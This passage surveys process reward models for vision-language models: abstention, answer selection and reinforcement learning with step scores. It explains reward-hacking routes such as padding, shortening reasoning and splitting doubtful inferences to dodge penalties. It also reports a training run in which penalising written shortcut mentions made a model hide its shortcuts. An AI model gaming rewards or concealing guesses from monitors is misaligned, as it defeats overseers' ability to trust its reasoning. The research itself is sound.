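Vision-language models could use such a warning. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) tested three frontier models and found that they rarely declined to answer under standard prompting. Even simple rules based on the models' confidence did better. The models tended to abstain when the image or text evidence was missing, but when it was degraded or contradictory, they interpreted it and answered.

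Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026), in *HumblePRM*, used step scores to teach models to abstain. Their PRM gives separate scores to a model's description of an image and to its judgement of whether the image shows enough to act on. An accurate description followed by unjustified confidence therefore gets a low score for the second step, even if the final answer happens to be right. They also trained an ORM on the same examples, with a label only for the final response, and used each as the reward for training two small vision-language models:

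| Policy model | Reward used in training | Accuracy on clear images | Abstention on ambiguous images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | None | 47.4% | 48.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | ORM | 54.7% | 48.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | PRM | 54.1% | 61.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | None | 60.1% | 59.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | ORM | 62.6% | 55.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | PRM | 63.2% | 63.6% |

A response counted as an abstention only if it declined to answer because the image was unclear. The PRM improved abstention in both models and did almost no harm on clear images. Because the ORM was trained on the same examples, the difference between the PRM and the ORM probably comes from the step labels.

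The exact rates are less reliable because GPT-5.4 both judged the responses and helped select the ambiguous images, and no people checked either job. When Reddy and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 different grading instructions, the abstention rate of the PRM-trained Qwen model rose to 91.1%, while that of the Gemma model fell to 38.8%. The PRM still beat the ORM for both models. However, because the questions concern safety, such as how to store unlabelled capsules, and the PRM served as a training reward, the experiment doesn't show whether users could treat a low score from a PRM like VisualPRM as a warning that an answer to a chart or geometry question is wrong.

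### Does the benefit carry over to new models and subjects?

VisualPRM was trained on image questions, but it also works on questions without images. Wang and colleagues tested it on solutions by six open models to GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and accuracy rose by 3.5 to 8.1 points. On MATH-500, the gains were 2.1 to 9.4 points. These tests have no voting baseline, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the PRM itself.

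The gains still depend on subject matter. In Zeng and colleagues' text-only tests, PRMs trained on mathematics barely beat voting in philosophy and history. VisualPRM's smallest gain was on MMMU, the benchmark with the widest range of subjects. It raised InternVL2.5-78B's score there by 0.7 points, or about six questions out of 900.

Selection seems to help least where the main difficulty is seeing the image correctly. Ahmadpour and colleagues tried 162 questions from MMBench, most of which test perception and recognition. Their results across 20 categories add up to 128 correct answers for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with one reasoned solution, 129 with best-of-N and 140 with voting. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the totals were 138, 137 and 139.

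Evidence on stronger policy models is mixed. DreamPRM helped o4-mini on MathVista, but with GPT-5-mini on MMMU, only DreamPRM-1.5 clearly beat voting, and its example weights came from questions very similar to MMMU's. Qiao and colleagues found that a standard PRM only matched voting on solutions by Qwen3-VL-8B. A PRM may need new training data as policy models improve, because the mistakes it learned to recognise become rarer.

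Stronger models can also do some of the checking themselves. Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 89.6% on MathVista by criticising and revising its own answers, compared with 85.8% for best-of-N. But self-revision lowered the scores of all three open models in the same study. An external verifier may therefore be most useful for models that can't yet correct themselves.

As models' scores on these benchmarks rise, selectors can also improve them less. In 2025, o4-mini already scored 80.6% on MathVista and GPT-5 scored 84.2% on MMMU, both with one solution per question. If a model answers 84% of 900 questions correctly, a perfect selector could add at most about 140 right answers, and a two-point lead over voting would be 18 questions. None of these results involves the frontier models of late 2026, so the gains measured on InternVL2.5 are a poor guide to how much an external PRM would improve those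 models.

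## What happens when a model is trained on step scores?

In reinforcement learning, a PRM's scores serve as a reward for the policy model. The policy model writes solutions, the PRM scores them, and each update makes high-scoring kinds of solution more likely. The policy model can therefore learn to produce whatever the PRM overrates. If this raises its reward without making it better at the task, it is called reward hacking. The risk is smaller when a PRM only chooses among N finished solutions, because its scores don't change the policy model and it can only pick mistakes that already appear in those solutions.

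Suppose the reward is the sum of the step scores, and the question asks for total umbrella sales, which are 65. One solution answers correctly in three steps. Another adds 40 and 25 wrongly and answers 55. A longer version of the wrong solution also includes five safe remarks, such as "The chart has two bars" and "One bar is for April".

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
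| Right | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 2.70 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.1 |
| Wrong, with five safe remarks | 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and five at 0.95 | 5.95 | 0.74 | 0.1 |

If the step scores are summed, the padded wrong solution scores more than twice as high as the right one. Averaging reduces the benefit of padding, but the padded solution would still score higher here if it had more than 30 safe remarks. Taking the minimum removes that benefit, but it favours solutions with few steps, since each additional step is another chance of a low score.

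### Why DeepSeek set PRMs aside

The main alternative to training on step scores is to reward only final answers that a program can check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a text-only model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained this way. The reward came from fixed rules that checked whether the answer was right and whether the response had the required format. Accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and the model learned to recheck its work.

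DeepSeek used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), as did most of the later projects on images. The policy model writes a group of solutions to the same question, and solution i with reward rᵢ gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes the tokens of a solution more likely if the solution's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If 4 of 16 solutions are right and get a reward of 1, each right solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in a solution gets the same advantage, whether or not its step is correct, and this is the main argument for adding step scores. For example, the umbrella solution that swaps the two bars but still reaches 15 would get 1.73 for its false first step as well as for its valid subtraction.

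DeepSeek nevertheless avoided learned reward models, both PRMs and ORMs, for reasoning tasks. It had found them vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training, and retraining them to keep up with the policy model would have taken more computation and complicated the process. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research ideas develop, DeepSeek had tried PRMs early in the project and dropped them. DeepSeek's researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. They concluded that a model-based process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking".

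DeepSeek used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety, where no rule can check the answer. But it added the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also argues that step rewards might stop a model from learning to correct itself. A model that tries an approach, sees that it fails and switches to another would get low scores for the failed steps, even if this kind of search leads it to the answer. The guide limits its argument to tasks with checkable answers. For creative writing, a reward based only on outcomes may not be enough.

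Developers of vision-language models have also mostly rewarded final answers. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, from April 2026, describes reinforcement learning with checkable rewards as widely used for these models. By its descriptions, only one of the 12 earlier reasoning models it lists for comparison, R1-VL, had step-by-step rewards, and those came from rules instead of a PRM. *StructReward* (Li, Sun and Zhao, August 2026) found that most multimodal methods still relied mainly on final answers.

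### Direct step rewards in multimodal mathematics

Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested whether DeepSeek's concern applied to images in *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model*. They built URSA-8B, an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model for mathematics, and trained a PRM from it on about 1.1 million examples. Most of the labels came from sampling, but about 300,000 examples were solutions into which Gemini 1.5 Flash had inserted a misreading of the image. When choosing among eight solutions per question, the PRM beat voting by 1.2 to 4.1 points on three benchmarks.

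Step scores from a process reward model worked poorly as a reward when Luo and colleagues tried two ways of adding them to the reward for a right answer. In one, they added the average step score to the reward for the whole solution. In the other, each step also got its own score as a reward. Both versions ended with lower accuracy than plain GRPO on 500 test questions. The trained model's solutions also became shorter and had fewer steps.

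Training on step scores can also shorten solutions, for a reason similar to the one behind padding. The sampled training data labeled every step after the first error as wrong, so the PRM tended to give later steps lower scores. If four steps score 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their average is 0.84, while a solution that jumps to its answer by the second step averages 0.93. The policy model therefore learned to do less reasoning.

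Luo and colleagues then looked for a part of the PRM's output that they could still trust. During training, the PRM remained about as good at choosing the best solution in a group and at spotting errors, even though its raw scores made a bad reward. They therefore used only sharp falls in the scores. If pⱼ is the score of step j, the largest relative fall is

δ = max over j of (pⱼ − pⱼ₊₁) / pⱼ.

In PS-GRPO, the method from Luo and colleagues, a wrong answer earns 0. A right answer earns 1 if δ, the largest relative fall from one step score to the next, is below 0.3, and 0.5 otherwise. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.5 include a 41% fall from the second step to the third, so a right answer would earn 0.5. Scores of 0.6, 0.55 and 0.5 are mostly lower, but no fall exceeds 10%, so a right answer would earn 1.

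Padding can't raise this reward above 1, and a wrong answer gets no reward for good steps. But a model could still avoid the penalty by spreading a doubtful inference over several small steps. Scores of 0.9, 0.65, 0.47 and 0.34, for example, never fall by 30% in a single step. A misreading in the first step may also go unpenalised if the PRM gives it a low score, because there is no earlier score to compare it with.

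After training on 15,000 examples, URSA-8B's average over six benchmarks rose from 54.7% to 58.2%. Luo and colleagues report a relative gain of 6.8% for PS-GRPO and 3.1% for plain GRPO with the same data, a difference of roughly two points. The size of the penalty mattered:

| Reward for a right answer after a sharp fall | Fall that triggers the penalty | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30% | 57.9% |
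| 0.5 | 20% | 57.0% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 58.2% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 57.3% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 57.5% |
| 0 | 30% | 55.8% |

(The last average is calculated from the six separate scores. The paper prints 56.3%.) When the PRM could cancel the whole reward for a right answer, the result was no better than plain GRPO, which averaged about 56.4%. All the milder settings did better than that, so the benefit doesn't depend on one lucky setting. The size of the gain is less certain, because the best setting is only 0.3 to 1.2 points ahead of the other mild ones on the same benchmarks used for the headline result. These benchmarks score answers, so they don't show whether the trained model's steps became sounder.

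### Lowering the reward for misread details

Perceval, the PRM in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, writes an analysis of a solution and then lists the exact phrases that misdescribe the image. It gives no scores for good steps. Its developers trained it on solutions by an open vision-language model, with Gemini 2.5 Pro marking the errors. Most of the questions require finding a particular object in a large picture.

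During GRPO training, the tokens in a listed phrase get a lower advantage:

A′ = A − α|A|, with α = 0.1.

All other tokens keep the advantage A. In the earlier example with four right solutions out of 16, a listed phrase would get 1.56 instead of 1.73 in a right solution, and −0.64 instead of −0.58 in a wrong one. Padding a solution can't raise its advantage, because Perceval can only lower advantages. But a misreading in a solution with the right answer still has a positive advantage. Even if Perceval caught the swapped bars in the umbrella chart, training would make that false step more likely, though by slightly less than the correct subtraction.

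The developers applied these penalties only to perception questions and used plain GRPO for the rest, including mathematics. Accuracy in per cent for two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL was:

| Benchmark | 3B, plain GRPO | 3B, with Perceval | 7B, plain GRPO | 7B, with Perceval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* (visual search) | 80.1 | 83.3 | 84.3 | 86.4 |
| BLINK | 49.1 | 48.8 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| MMStar | 55.3 | 55.8 | 62.0 | 63.8 |
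| MME-RealWorld-Lite | 46.8 | 47.6 | 49.5 | 50.0 |
| RealWorldQA | 62.1 | 64.9 | 66.4 | 67.4 |
| MathVision | 23.4 | 26.3 | 28.0 | 30.9 |
| MathVista | 65.1 | 65.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| ChartQA | 83.3 | 86.5 | 85.2 | 84.4 |

Perceval helped in 14 of the 16 comparisons, with average gains of 1.7 points for the smaller model and 1.1 for the larger one. This is a fair test of the PRM because the baseline is the same training without it. Results on individual benchmarks are less reliable. V* has only 191 images, so the two models' gains there amount to six and four questions. The MathVision percentages appear to come from a subset of 304 questions, in which case each model's gain there would be nine questions.

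As with PS-GRPO, a stronger penalty made results worse. With α = 0.3, the smaller model did worse than it did with plain GRPO on three of the four benchmarks tested. The developers suggest that listed phrases also contain harmless words, such as articles and prepositions, and that penalizing these heavily adds noise to training.

They also looked for reward hacking by tracking the share of solutions in which Perceval found an error. The share fell at first and then levelled off. They argue that it would have kept falling if the model were learning to deceive Perceval. This is weak evidence, because the test relies on Perceval to find errors even if the model has learned to deceive it. A model that had learned to write vaguer descriptions, with fewer claims to check, could produce the same curve. To check for this, people would need to read a sample of solutions from early and late in training,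 including some that Perceval passed. The benchmark gains are better evidence that the model improved.

### Reusing step labels without a scorer

*StructReward* describes a way to reward steps with no learned scorer running during training. Li, Sun and Zhao took solutions from VisualPRM's training data and kept one reference solution per question, with only the steps labelled correct. The policy model has to state a short result at the end of every step. A program then compares these results with the reference results in order, and each reference result can match only once. The reward is

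0.10F + 0.25C + 0.75CS(1 + 0.15K),

where F is 1 if the format is valid, C is 1 if the final answer is right, S is the share of the model's steps that match, and K is 1 if the last step's result agrees with the final answer. For well-formatted, consistent solutions, this gives:

| Solution | S | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, three of four steps match | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| The same solution with four padding steps | 0.375 | 0.67 |
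| Right answer in a single step that matches | 1 | 1.21 |
| Wrong answer, three of four steps match | 0.75 | 0.10 |

Padding lowers the reward, and steps that match the reference get no reward if the answer is wrong. But the single-step solution gets the highest reward, because the program doesn't check how many of the reference steps the model covered. The policy model is first trained on solutions with 3 to 12 steps, which should discourage it from skipping steps, but the reward itself favours short solutions, as the average step score did for Luo and colleagues.

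Matching also gives little credit to the steps of a valid solution that takes a different route from the reference, as Li, Sun and Zhao acknowledge. The reference labels come from sampling, so a harmless misreading could remain in the reference as a "correct" step. If the reference for the umbrella question had the bars swapped, the policy model would score higher by repeating the mistake than by reading the chart correctly.

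The full method raised average accuracy over four benchmarks from 50.8% to 54.4% for Qwen3-VL-2B, from 60.3% to 64.4% for the 4B model and from 66.2% to 70.6% for the 8B model. These figures don't show how much the step reward contributed, because they compare the full method with the original Qwen models, and the method also includes fine-tuning on 5,000 worked solutions and exercises in judging answers and finding planted errors. Versions without some of these exercises scored 0.9 and 1.4 points lower, but Li, Sun and Zhao didn't test a version that rewarded only final answers or repeat the training with different seeds.

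### Where step scores have returned

Step scores are most useful when the final answer is a poor indicator of the quality of the steps before it. For example, some newer models draw images as part of their reasoning, such as a view of a room from another angle. These models may answer correctly after a useless drawing or wrongly after a good one.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Interleaved Multi-Modal Reasoning as a Unified Decision Process*, trained such a model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-5.2 scored each intermediate image on its accuracy, its freedom from invented content, its usefulness for the answer and its risk of misleading a reader. These scores adjusted the advantage of the image only, while the text learned from the final answer. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks was:

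| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 62.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, final answers only | 62.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, final answers and image scores | 65.2% |

The image scores account for most of the gain from reinforcement learning here. This is better evidence for step rewards than the *StructReward* results, because the last two rows differ only in the judge's scores. The judge is a large general model instead of a trained PRM, and Hu and colleagues note that it makes training slower and more expensive. They suggest training a small PRM to replace it, though a small PRM might be easier to exploit.

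Step scores have also returned for teaching models to abstain when an image is unclear, as in the experiments by Reddy and colleagues.

### When training changes what the model admits

Training on step scores optimises the text of the reasoning as well as the answer. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

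Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives further details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The training run was small and not part of any production model. The 61% refers to how often words related to such shortcuts appeared. Meanwhile, features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. If these features track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The number of unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, while the number mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, such mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

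A PRM could have a similar effect. Suppose a model can't read the May bar and writes, "The bar is blurred, so I will guess 25." If the PRM gives this step a low score, the model can get a higher score by making the same guess but writing "The bar is at 25." A person checking the solution then couldn't tell that the model had guessed. This would undermine the oversight argument for process supervision, which depends on steps that show how the model reached its answer.

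Google's run penalized shortcuts instead of scoring each step for correctness, and it did not involve a multimodal PRM, so the result shows a risk but not how large the effect would be for a model like URSA-8B. A PRM that checks claims against the image should make concealment harder, because it can reject a false reading however confidently the model states it. It would still miss a correct guess presented as an observation.

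One precaution is to score only part of what the model writes. DeepSeek applied its helpfulness reward only to the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning before it. A developer could apply step scores to the solution that users see and leave the model's preliminary reasoning unscored. Training would then put less pressure on the model to hide guesses in that reasoning, and monitors could compare it with the solution.
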